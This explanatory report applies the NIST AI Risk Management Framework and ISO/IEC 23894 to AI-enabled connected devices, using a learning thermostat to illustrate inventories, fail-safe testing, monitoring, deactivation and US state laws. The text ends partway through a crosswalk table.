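# Applying the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to AI-Enabled Connected Devices

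## What the two documents are, and what makes a connected device different

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 23894 are voluntary guides to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. Both were published in early 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and neither has a chapter on devices. An AI-enabled connected device is a physical product with a network connection whose behaviour depends on a learned model, which is a program trained on data instead of written as explicit rules. A simple example is a home thermostat that learns when the house is likely to be empty and turns the heating down. Cameras that recognise faces, wearable heart monitors and vibration sensors on factory motors can also be devices of this kind.

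### Two voluntary documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released its framework on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A thermostat that switches a boiler fits that definition. The core of the document is a list of outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST is now revising the text.

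ISO/IEC 23894 followed eleven days later, on 6 February 2023, and is 26 pages long (IEC, 2023). A joint subcommittee on AI of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) drafted it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) is for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use "products, systems and services" with AI in them, which plainly includes physical products. It is short because it supplements ISO 31000:2018, the general ISO guidelines on managing risk. It follows the same clause order and adds advice where AI calls for it. Several clauses add nothing, so a company needs to read the two documents together.

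Neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 23894 requires a particular test or record, although people often write that "the standards require" one. Entries in the AI RMF describe outcomes for an organisation to aim for, such as "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". NIST adds that "Actions do not constitute a checklist", lets each organisation choose among the entries according to its resources, and does not prescribe how much risk anyone should tolerate. ISO and IEC reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the advice in ISO/IEC 23894 uses "should". The word "requirements" appears in its second clause, but in stock wording that introduces a list of reference works, and the chief work on that list, ISO 31000, is itself subtitled *Guidelines*. ISO states that companies cannot use ISO 31000 for certification, and ISO/IEC 23894 extends that guidance without making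 it certifiable.

A binding obligation has to come from outside the two documents, such as from a statute, a regulator or a contract. If a hotel chain writes the AI RMF into its purchasing terms for thermostats, the contract binds the supplier to follow it. NIST tells organisations to follow existing legal and sector rules on risk, and to set reasonable limits of their own where there are none.

Certification falls under a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the British standards body BSI, describes that system as certifiable. An auditor certifies the organisation's way of working, so a thermostat maker can hold a certificate while one of its models performs badly in cold houses, because nobody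 tested the thermostat to award it. A supplier that advertises a product as "certified to ISO/IEC 23894" has probably mixed up the two standards, and a buyer should ask which certificate the supplier holds and what it covers.

### From "AI" to "SI" in US documents

Readers of NIST's recent publications will see a new term for AI. On 29 September 2026, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the change applies to websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, but that agencies need not rewrite older ones. The AI RMF of 2023 therefore keeps its name for now.

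The legal meaning has not changed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which is the existing statutory definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but "SI" in a NIST report from late 2026 covers devices such as an AI-enabled thermostat.

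NIST's own pages now mix the old and new terms. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page on AI, had its new title by 30 September 2026 but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" by its old name. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on what earlier documents would have called AI incidents, and on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning. The order does not apply to ISO and IEC documents because neither body is a US agency. A device maker searching for guidance should try both terms and expect contracts and state laws to keep using "AI".

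### Two meanings of "risk"

The word "risk" causes a less visible vocabulary problem that matters more in practice. In a note to its principles, ISO/IEC warns that international standards define the term in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion. ISO defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while safety engineers define it as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

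*AI security and cyber risk in IoT systems* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2024) sets out the classical harm-based calculation of risk. The analyst lists N scenarios and gives each a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole set R = {s, p, x} over those scenarios, and the analyst ranks them by multiplying p by x. Because x measures only damage, the calculation leaves out beneficial outcomes.

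Suppose the thermostat maker has trained a new model that will probably save more energy than the old one. Nobody is certain how much, and the saving may well beat the company's target. In the ISO sense this uncertainty is a risk, with an upside the company should plan for, though a safety engineer sees no risk in it because nobody gets hurt however much energy the model saves. The same model also has a small chance of judging a house to be empty while an elderly man lies ill upstairs in January. This is the risk that matters to the safety engineer, but in the ISO sense it matters only as far as it affects the company's objectives. If those cover only sales and energy savings, a risk register that follows the definition to the letter could rank it low. The company can fix this by making occupants' safety an objective in its own right, which fits ISO/IEC's advice to consider the effect of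 the whole system on its environment and stakeholders.

The AI RMF uses both senses of risk. NIST first defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which may be positive or negative, and credits ISO 31000 for the wording. For negative impacts, it then narrows the definition to the magnitude and likelihood of harm, including harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to the organisation. A team that works with both documents can avoid long arguments by noting which sense applies to each entry in its records.

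Either sense is hard to quantify. Radanliev and colleagues argue that, as of 2024, the industry had no probabilistic data on how likely attacks on connected devices are or what they would cost. Even for cyber risk in general, the impact estimates they collect range from $300 billion to more than $2 trillion. This is a good reason to treat a precise-looking probability in a device maker's risk table as a judgement until the maker produces the data behind it.

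### The parts of a device

The learned model is only one part of the product. Most AI-enabled connected devices have some version of the parts below.

| Part | What it does | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Turns something physical into data | Measures temperature and detects movement |
| Firmware | Runs the hardware and the fixed rules | Reads the sensors and enforces a minimum temperature |
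| Model | Turns data into a prediction or decision | Estimates whether anyone is at home |
| Actuator | Turns a decision into a physical effect | Switches the boiler on or off |
| Network link | Carries data and commands | Connects to the home Wi-Fi |
| Cloud service | Stores and processes data on remote servers | Keeps the heating history and retrains the model |
| App | Lets the owner see and change settings | Shows the schedule on a phone |
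| Update channel | Delivers new firmware or a new model | Downloads and installs both overnight |

Some products lack a part. A camera that only sends alerts, for example, has no actuator, so any physical effects come through the person who reads the alert. A fault in any part can spoil the result. An accurate model is no help if the boiler switch sticks or a stranger controls the app. ISO/IEC therefore advises organisations to manage the risk of the whole system, with all its technologies, and not just the AI component.

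The model can run on the device, on a gateway or in the cloud. A model on the device responds quickly, still works when the internet connection fails and can keep household data in the house, but it has to fit a small processor and little memory. A gateway, a local box that links a group of devices to the wider network, has room for a larger model and can combine readings from several rooms or machines, but if it fails, every device that relies on it loses the model. In the cloud, the maker can run the largest models and replace them centrally, but each decision then depends on the network connection, the data leaves the building, and a thermostat may start to behave differently although nothing in the house has changed. Many products use a small model on the device for urgent decisions and a larger one in the cloud for the rest.

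### What sets these devices apart

The NIST bulletin *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) names operational technology (computing that monitors or controls physical equipment), the Internet of Things (networked everyday and industrial objects) and super intelligence as separate risk disciplines that an enterprise should bring together. A connected device with a learned model can fall under all three, and six features make guidance written for AI in general awkward to apply to it.

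The plainest difference is that a connected device's outputs have physical effects. Radanliev and colleagues give the examples of a compromised algorithm that throws a city's traffic into chaos and of altered inputs that make a security camera overlook an intruder. Both are illustrations, not recorded incidents, but the mechanism is ordinary. A wrong output goes straight to a motor, a valve or a lock, often without anyone checking it first. In setting priorities, a device team should follow NIST's guidance that any risk of serious injury or death is the most urgent, and its warning that even systems that interact only with other computers can have safety consequences further down the line. Another passage in the AI RMF could mislead the team. In it, NIST suggests that such systems may deserve lower priority at first if they learn from non-sensitive data, such as data from the physical environment.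 A vibration sensor on a pump seems to fit that description.

Limited computing power restricts a device's defences as well as its model. Radanliev and colleagues report that, because connected devices are cheap, people generally assume makers cannot secure them adequately and protection belongs in the communications network. This assumption is convenient for makers, but it leaves the device exposed whenever its owner connects it to a poorly protected network. Limited memory also leaves little room for logs, so after a failure an investigator may have no record of what the sensor measured or what the model inferred from it.

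Connected devices have long service lives compared with software. A thermostat or an industrial sensor may stay in use for ten years or more, while the routers, phones and laws around it change several times. Devices of different makes and ages then have to work together, which Radanliev and colleagues count among the most challenging aspects of risk in connected systems. NIST treats reliability as a goal for a system's entire lifetime. But it also expects to complete a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028, so a device installed this year could easily outlast the edition of the framework that its maker used.

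After the sale, the maker no longer owns the product. The householder chooses the room, the Wi-Fi password and whether to accept updates. In a rented flat, the landlord may own the thermostat, the tenant uses it and a third company runs the cloud service. Radanliev and colleagues link this spread of ownership and control to the number of attacks through previously unknown flaws. The spread also limits what the maker can find out, since intellectual property, contracts and market conditions can all restrict the tracking of customers' use. ISO/IEC recommends recording such restrictions as part of the risk process. NIST points out that a company deploying somebody else's model may also lack knowledge, because it may not recognise that its use carries risks the developer never considered.

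A fleet is all the units in service that share a design, a model or an update channel. A fault in something they share can make them all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A bad switch in one thermostat leaves one house cold, but a faulty model sent to a thousand thermostats may leave all thousand houses cold on the same night, when every repair service is busy. Attackers can also reuse one break-in across the fleet and assemble the hijacked devices into a botnet, a network that floods another target with traffic. The victim may have no connection with the owners or the maker, so a risk assessment that considers only harm to customers will miss this one.

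Finally, a device's behaviour can change after sale. An over-the-air update can install new firmware or a new model. Continuous learning alters the model's behaviour through data it meets in service. With drift, the model stays the same but its surroundings change. For example, a family gets a dog, the motion sensor detects it, and the thermostat heats the house all day while nobody is home. NIST cautions that some risks are latent at first and grow as systems adapt, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what happens in real use. ISO/IEC warns that continuous learning can affect a company's ability to meet its contractual obligations and guarantees, and advises companies to consider the scope of those contracts carefully. A five-year guarantee of energy savings, for example, covers models that the maker has not yet trained.

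## What the NIST framework asks an organisation to do

The AI RMF has two parts. In the first, NIST describes what makes an AI system trustworthy. In the second, called the Core, it lists outcomes. A device team will spend most of its time in the Core, but will need the definitions from the first part to understand many of the entries.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The thermostat from the previous section could fail on any of them.

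| Characteristic | Meaning | A failure in the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Meets the needs of its intended use, and keeps doing so for a given time under given conditions | The model works in flats but not in large houses |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | The heating stays off and the pipes freeze |
| Secure and resilient | Keeps out unauthorised users, and withstands or recovers from unexpected events | A stranger controls the boiler through the app |
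| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and somebody answers for its results | Nobody can find out which model was running when the house went cold |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | The app shows "eco event" and no reason |
| Privacy-enhanced | Limits intrusion and gives people control over information about themselves | The heating history reveals when the family is on holiday |
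| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does not work worse for some groups in ways that harm them | The motion sensor misses people who move very little |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A secure and private thermostat is useless if it cannot tell whether anyone is at home. Accountability and transparency affect all the other characteristics, because outsiders have trouble checking any of them in an opaque system. The characteristics also overlap. If the thermostat's motion sensor misses people who move very little, it treats disabled residents unfairly and can endanger them by turning down the heat in winter.

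Some of the characteristics conflict. If movement data never leaves the house, the family keeps its privacy, but the maker has less data for retraining and the model may be less accurate. NIST says analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it, so the organisation has to choose according to the values at stake and justify its choice openly. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgement.

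### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides four functions into 19 categories, and those categories into 72 subcategories. Govern 1.6, for example, is the sixth subcategory in the first category of the Govern function.

| Function | Its categories, in brief | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 1 policies and procedures; 2 accountability and training; 3 diversity of the workforce and roles in human oversight; 4 risk culture; 5 engagement with people outside the team; 6 suppliers | 19 |
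| Map | 1 context; 2 type of system; 3 capabilities, benefits and costs; 4 components; 5 impacts on people and society | 18 |
| Measure | 1 methods and metrics; 2 evaluation of the trustworthy characteristics; 3 tracking of risks over time; 4 feedback on the measurements themselves | 22 |
| Manage | 1 priorities and responses; 2 raising benefits and limiting harm; 3 third parties; 4 monitoring of treatments, recovery and communication | 13 |

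Measure 2 is by far the largest category, with 13 subcategories. It connects the two parts of the AI RMF because Measure 2.5 to 2.11 cover each of the seven characteristics in turn, from validity to fairness.

Govern comes first, because the later work needs people with the authority to make decisions and an acceptable level of risk to judge results against. NIST expects most organisations to go on to Map, where they record what the device is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. They should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the device. The thermostat maker might find that a simple timer saves nearly as much energy, and stop there. If it goes ahead, it tests the device under Measure and acts on the results under Manage, which opens with another decision on whether to proceed.

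Once governance is in place, an organisation may take the functions in any order, and NIST expects it to repeat them. For a connected device, each new model and any drift are reasons to return to Map. For example, a family's new dog takes the thermostat outside its tested conditions, the range of inputs and surroundings in which the maker has shown that the model works. The old test results then no longer apply to the device in that house.

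Since organisations may choose among the entries, a small device maker can start with the ten that matter most for devices (eight subcategories and two whole categories). NIST does not specify what evidence would satisfy any of them. The Playbook, its online companion to the Core, lists suggested actions for every subcategory, but NIST says readers may use as many or as few as they like. The maker therefore has to decide what evidence would convince a sceptical outsider.

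### Knowing what is in service

Under Govern 1.6, an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems. A list of products may be enough for a software company, but a device maker needs to know which model runs on each unit, because two identical thermostats may run different models a year after they leave the factory. Suppose a maker has sold 1,000 thermostats. Its inventory shows 940 with the current model, 45 with an older one because the owners declined the update, and 15 that have not connected for six months. The maker has good evidence for Govern 1.6 if its staff can produce this breakdown on request and trace a faulty model to the homes that have it. An inventory with a single line for "smart thermostat" would not show which units to recall.

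Under Govern 1.7, the organisation should have a process for phasing out an AI system safely, without increasing risk. A connected thermostat stays on the wall and still controls a boiler after its cloud service closes, so the company can't retire it safely just by shutting down a server and telling its customers, as it usually can with ordinary software. Suitable evidence would be a retirement plan and a test showing that a unit keeps heating the house on a fixed schedule after permanently losing the cloud service. The plan should also cover deleting household data and cancelling the device's passwords and keys.

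Govern 6 and Map 4 deal with third-party components. Govern 6 covers the organisation's supplier policies, including a fallback for when high-risk third-party data or AI fails. Under Map 4, the team identifies the risks of every component in a particular system and the controls on each. A maker that buys its occupancy model could satisfy Govern 6 with a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes to the model, together with a record of a trial with the model unavailable. For Map 4, it could list each component's supplier, version, known risks and controls. Map 4 mentions "third-party software and data" but not hardware, so a team that follows it literally could overlook the boiler switch. Elsewhere in the AI RMF, NIST does include hardware among third-party risks. It also warns that a supplier may measure risk differently from its customer or not disclose its methods. A supplier's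 accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence until the maker knows which homes it came from.

### Limits, failure and attack

Under Map 2.2, an organisation should document the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. For the thermostat, a useful document would state the types of home used in the tests, their indoor temperatures, and whether they had pets or residents who rarely moved. It would also explain how the householder can correct a wrong guess. "Performance may vary" does not satisfy the entry, because nobody could use it to decide whether the device suits a particular house.

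Measure 2.6 is the most demanding of the ten entries. NIST expects the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. Residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, must also stay within the organisation's tolerance. Safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness, live monitoring and response times to failures.

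The maker first has to work out what a safe failure is. For a thermostat, the safest state is probably a moderate fixed temperature, which the firmware maintains without the model. Many machines can fail safely by switching off, but a thermostat that does so in January can let the pipes freeze, and one that stays on can overheat a baby's bedroom. To test the fixed setting, testers can unplug the motion sensor, feed the model readings from outside its tested conditions and cut the network connection. They record how long the firmware takes to take over and how cold or hot the house gets. An accuracy score cannot replace this test, because it measures how the model performs in normal operation.

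Measure 2.7 covers security and resilience. NIST lists three common concerns: adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong output), data poisoning (corruption of the training data), and theft of the model or its data through the points where the system accepts requests. On a thermostat, the app and the update channel are probably easier to attack than the model, and an attacker who controls the update channel can simply replace the model. The evidence should therefore cover attacks on the whole product as well as on the model, and how quickly a unit returns to normal afterwards.

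In November 2026, NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning that could help a team find gaps in its security tests. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, so the maker of a simple occupancy model will need only some of it. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

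### Monitoring and deactivation

Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1 both concern devices in service and are easy to confuse. Measure 2.4 covers monitoring how the system and its components behave. Manage 4.1 covers carrying out a plan for what happens next, including users' reports, ways to appeal or override a decision, incident response, recovery and change management. A dashboard that nobody has to check may therefore satisfy Measure 2.4 on paper, but not Manage 4.1. For Measure 2.4, the thermostat maker could track how often residents turn the heating back up after the model has turned it down. The figure would miss residents who are cold and leave the setting alone, but a sudden rise would be good reason to investigate. For Manage 4.1, the maker could keep a dated record of each alert, who dealt with it and the fix that followed.

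NIST's recent security work also supports monitoring. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. NIST presents the new proof as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. On that view, a security test before sale cannot replace monitoring afterwards. This is difficult for device makers. In the illustration, the maker gets no data from 15 of the thermostats and may have no right to collect much from the rest.

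Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have working mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance does not match its intended use, and the people responsible should know that the job is theirs. The best evidence is a rehearsal in which a named employee withdraws a model from a group of test units and the team records how many return to the previous version and how long they take. A remote command will not reach a thermostat whose owner has changed the Wi-Fi password, so the resident also needs a way to turn off the learned behaviour on the device itself, without the app or the network.

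### What NIST leaves to the user

None of the ten entries comes with a threshold, a test method, a named control or a level of acceptable risk. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and under Map 1.5 each organisation determines its own. A company with a high tolerance can therefore meet even the strictly worded Measure 2.6 with a riskier device.

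Two hypothetical companies each have 1,000 thermostats in occupied houses. The first accepts that its model will wrongly judge a house to be empty on one night in 100. The second accepts one night in 10,000, and adds a hardware switch that turns on the boiler below 12°C whatever the model decides. The first company should expect ten mistakes every night and the second about one every ten nights. Both can write down their tolerance, test against it, document the residual risk, and then truthfully claim to be aligned with the AI RMF.

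Leaving so much open is reasonable. A limit on missed occupants would be irrelevant to a heart monitor or a motor sensor, and even for thermostats the right limit depends on the climate and on who lives in the house. NIST also notes that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. A limit set in 2023 might therefore have held every sector to a poor test.

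Because organisations set their own thresholds, buyers and regulators cannot compare two products by their claims of alignment with the framework. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions about risk tolerance remain unresolved. It adds that using the AI RMF will not by itself create the right incentives. This freedom does little harm in a team's internal work, because competent engineers can set their own thresholds. But a buyer learns almost nothing from the word "aligned" and should ask for the thresholds and the test results. The buyer should also ask which risks the supplier cannot measure or has decided not to measure, since a supplier following Measure 1.1 should have documented them.

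### Profiles and critical infrastructure

A profile can fill some of these gaps. It selects and adapts AI RMF outcomes for one sector, technology or use. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes three kinds. Use-case profiles apply the Core to a particular setting, such as hiring. Cross-sectoral profiles cover a technology or activity that many sectors share, such as large language models or cloud services. Temporal profiles describe how an organisation manages AI risk now (a current profile) or how it wants to (a target profile). The organisation can compare the two to list the work it needs to do. If the thermostat maker can deactivate a model only by emailing its customers, but wants to be able to roll it back remotely within a day, it has a gap under Manage 2.4.

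NIST does not prescribe a format for profiles. An industry group could use the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET advises profile writers to include example uses and explain why they chose each one, for instance because it is common or carries large and imminent risks.

NIST has not published an AI RMF profile for connected devices. (Its Cyber AI Profile belongs to the separate Cybersecurity Framework.) The closest is a planned profile for critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, such as power and water. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a NIST concept note dated 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) explain that the profile will cover AI in operational technology and industrial control systems as well as in ordinary computing. They list explainability, deterministic behaviour,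 graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements.

Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always produces the same output. Control engineers usually also want that output within a known time. A fixed model on fixed hardware can meet both requirements. Continuous learning makes this much harder, because the model's response to the same reading may change from one day to the next. A deterministic model can still make the same mistake every time, so determinism does not guarantee quality.

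A system that degrades gracefully loses its abilities in stages. A thermostat that loses access to the cloud might fall back on a smaller model on the device, then on last week's schedule, and finally on a fixed temperature. Fail-safe operation requires the device to reach a state that does no harm when nothing else works. The optimisation system in Sheh and Stanley's example also alerts human supervisors as its performance falls. Without such an alert, a device may run for months in its weakest mode before anyone notices.

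Two of their other examples are close to connected devices. One is a plant monitoring system that resists adversarial input and checks for changes that take it outside its "verified regions of validity", in effect combining Map 2.2 and Measure 2.4. The other covers robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers. These controllers limit the damage a learned model can do, much as the thermostat's firmware does by enforcing a minimum temperature.

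The concept note is two pages and contains no thresholds or tests. Sheh and Stanley are still asking operators which existing policies need to be reinterpreted before they can apply to AI in infrastructure. The finished profile should help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require, so a sensor maker may first encounter it as a list of questions from a water company. To gather input, NIST uses its *Concept Note* page to invite people from every infrastructure sector and its supply chain to join a mailing list and a Slack channel.

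### The revision of AI RMF 1.0

As of early December 2026, NIST had released neither a draft of the infrastructure profile nor a revised AI RMF. Its AI topic page, last updated on 30 September, still lists the profile as a concept note, and on the framework's home page NIST says only that version 1.0 "is being revised". NIST will raise the version number's first digit for a major revision and the second for a minor one. It has not published an "AI RMF 2.0", so a supplier that claims to follow one is mistaken.

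One part of the revision is already public. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) page, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Govern 3, which begins with workforce diversity, will probably change, and Measure 2.12 on environmental impact may change too. The ten device entries do not deal with these subjects, so a maker has little reason to wait for the new version, provided it records that it worked from version 1.0. NIST will update the Playbook after it finishes revising the framework.

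### Legal weight in 2026

No general federal law obliges a private device maker to use the AI RMF, although some states give it legal weight. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. The base AI RMF should qualify, and ISO/IEC 23894 arguably does too. But the defence is of little use to most device makers because the act mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company would not normally violate it by selling a thermostat that leaves a house cold by mistake.

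Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a broader reward for following the AI RMF. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It gave a company a defence if the company found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado replaced the act in 2026, before its main duties took effect. The narrower new law, due to apply from January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people when automated technology influences such a decision and to explain unfavourable results. It drops the risk management programme, which was the reason the old act referred to the AI RMF.

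Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is more relevant to devices. Where certain AI systems wholly or partly control a critical infrastructure facility, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers the AI RMF, the ISO/IEC standard for AI management systems or another recognised framework. The Act imposes a duty rather than offering a reward, but the duty is light because an operator that has considered the guidance could still depart from a particular entry for a good reason.

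## What ISO/IEC 23894 asks, and how it lines up with the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 23894 covers much of the same ground as the AI RMF, but as a process instead of a list of outcomes. An organisation decides what matters to it, looks for risks, judges them, responds and keeps checking. Anyone who has used ISO 31000 will recognise the sequence. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), has identical text. (CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.)

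### Three parts inherited from ISO 31000

Clause 4 contains principles, clause 5 an organisational framework and clause 6 a process. The principles describe good risk management in general. At the thermostat maker, the framework would be the policies and roles senior managers set up for the whole company, and the process would be the work the product team repeats for each new thermostat or model.

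ISO/IEC 23894 adds nothing about AI to three of its eight principles: that risk management should be part of all the organisation's activities, structured and comprehensive, and customised by each organisation. Its advice on the other five is more useful to a device maker. Under the "inclusive" principle, the company should consult people inside and outside the organisation, who may notice groups that are outliers in the training data. For example, a disability charity would probably realise sooner than an engineer that a motion sensor misses residents who rarely move. The "dynamic" principle matters more than usual for AI because the systems, the law and customers' expectations can all change quickly.

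The remaining three principles concern evidence, people and learning. Developers should track how others use their systems and allow for how little history a new technology has to learn from. They should consider how a system interacts with existing social patterns, including those that affect fairness and safety. They should also look for previously unknown risks and follow other organisations' failures. A thermostat maker, for example, could follow such failures by reading its competitors' recall notices.

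The framework in clause 5 includes less guidance specific to AI. Only three of the eleven sub-clauses after its general introduction go beyond ISO 31000. Under the clause on leadership, top managers should consider publishing statements about their commitment to managing AI risk. Such statements are easy to produce and are poor evidence about any particular device. The clause on roles is more practical, in that managers should name the people who have authority to address AI risks and those responsible for setting up and monitoring the process.

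Most of the new advice in clause 5 concerns the organisation's context. ISO/IEC suggests comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces, including the risks it reduces and the ones it transfers. An old dial thermostat wastes gas whenever the family forgets to turn it down. A learning thermostat wastes less, but residents whom the sensor misses face a new risk. The comparison can also favour the new device, and a team that counts only that device's failures would overlook this. CEN-CENELEC's edition also warns that ready-made AI tools let a company build a system without fully understanding its limits, which could easily happen at a heating firm with no data scientists.

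### The process, step by step

The process starts with a general clause, 6.1, which emphasises managing risk within each AI project. The project team should share problems and lessons with the rest of the organisation. If the thermostat team finds that its occupancy model misses people who are asleep, the team that uses the same model in a burglar alarm needs to know.

**Communication and consultation (6.2).** ISO/IEC 23894 adds one sentence to ISO 31000 here, saying that an AI system may affect more people than the organisation first foresaw, including people in other parts of society. When a home goes cold, for example, the residents are easier to identify than the downstairs neighbour whose ceiling collapses after a pipe bursts.

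**Scope, context and criteria (6.3).** The main addition is an inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI, which should become part of its risk process. When setting the scope, the organisation should consider the purpose of each AI system and which tasks belong to each level of the organisation. It then describes the context and sets its risk criteria, the thresholds for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

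**Risk assessment (6.4).** Assessment has three stages: identifying risks, analyzing their consequences and likelihood, and evaluating the results against the criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 expands identification the most, giving it about three of the nine pages in clause 6 and dividing it into five topics that ISO 31000 does not separate. An invented risk for the thermostat shows how the five topics fit together.

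| Topic | Illustrative entry for the thermostat |
|---|---|
| Assets and their value | The residents' health, the heating system and the household's data |
| Risk source | Training data with few people who sit still |
| Event and outcome | The model judges an occupied house to be empty and turns down the heating |
| Existing control | A hardware switch that starts the boiler below 12°C |
| Consequence | A resident spends the night in a cold room |

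It makes sense to list controls before consequences. Without the switch, the consequence could be frozen pipes or a death.

The team can now analyse the risk. Suppose the model makes this mistake on one night in 10,000. In a fleet of 1,000 thermostats, that comes to about 37 nights a year. If the room falls below 16°C on a fifth of them, that is about seven cold nights. If the company's criterion allows only five a year, the risk is too high and the team has to treat it. The company has to set the criterion before the analysis, following the standard's clause order. Otherwise, it could set the limit at eight after seeing the result and leave the risk untreated.

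**Treatment (6.5).** The organisation selects a response, such as avoiding, reducing, sharing or accepting the risk, and then prepares and carries out a plan. The thermostat maker could raise the switch's setting from 12°C to 16°C, but this wouldn't start a boiler that has broken down, so some residual risk would remain. ISO 31000 also allows an organisation to take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, which follows from ISO's broader definition of risk.

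Under **monitoring and review (6.6)** and **recording and reporting (6.7)**, the organisation checks whether its treatments work and whether anything has changed, and keeps records that others can use. Treatment, monitoring and recording together take up about as many pages as identification alone, so the standard gives a device maker comparatively little guidance on the years after the sale. A team has to buy the full text from ISO to get the detailed advice on assessment and treatment.

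### Objectives, risk sources and the life cycle

ISO/IEC 23894 also has three informative annexes, which offer examples and background. Annex A covers AI-related objectives, and *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists eleven. Safety, security, robustness and maintainability concern the device, while fairness, privacy, accountability, and transparency with explainability concern the people it affects. The other three are environmental impact, AI expertise, and the availability and quality of training and test data.

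Most of the objectives in Annex A overlap with NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Annex A also lists maintainability, which matters for a device that may hang on a wall for ten years, and expertise, which matters because somebody has to understand the model after its original developers leave. It has no entry called validity, which NIST treats as the base for the other characteristics, so a team that works only from Annex A should also ask whether the device does its job.

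Annex B covers risk sources. ANSI lists seven, and each could apply to the thermostat.

| Risk source in Annex B | Possible example in the thermostat |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | Pets, guests and open-plan rooms confuse the motion sensor |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | The installer cannot tell why the heating went off |
| Level of automation | The boiler responds to the model's guess before anyone checks it |
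| Machine learning | The training data came mostly from flats |
| System hardware | Dust covers the sensor or the boiler switch sticks |
| System life cycle | The cloud service closes while the thermostat is still in use |
| Technology readiness | The model has worked in a laboratory but never through a winter |

Annex B is stronger than the AI RMF on hardware, which NIST leaves out of its Map 4 entry on third-party components. But attackers and the network connection don't appear in any of Annex B's seven headings. Annex A lists security as an objective, so a team could write down "keep the thermostat secure" and then find no Annex B heading that points to the app's password or the update channel. For a connected device, the team should add attackers and the network connection to the list.

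Annex C gives an example of how the risk process fits the life cycle of an AI system, from conception to retirement. The stages a project covers directly affect its scope, context and criteria. For instance, a team designing a thermostat can still change the sensor, while a team retiring one has to work with the devices already installed in people's homes.

### The official crosswalk

Companies that follow one document often have customers who ask about the other, so NIST publishes an official crosswalk, a table showing which clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 correspond to which functions of the AI RMF.

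| AI RMF function | Matching clauses in ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|
| Govern | 5.2 leadership; 5.3 integration; 5.4.1–5.4.5 design of the framework; 5.6 evaluation of the framework; 6.1 general |
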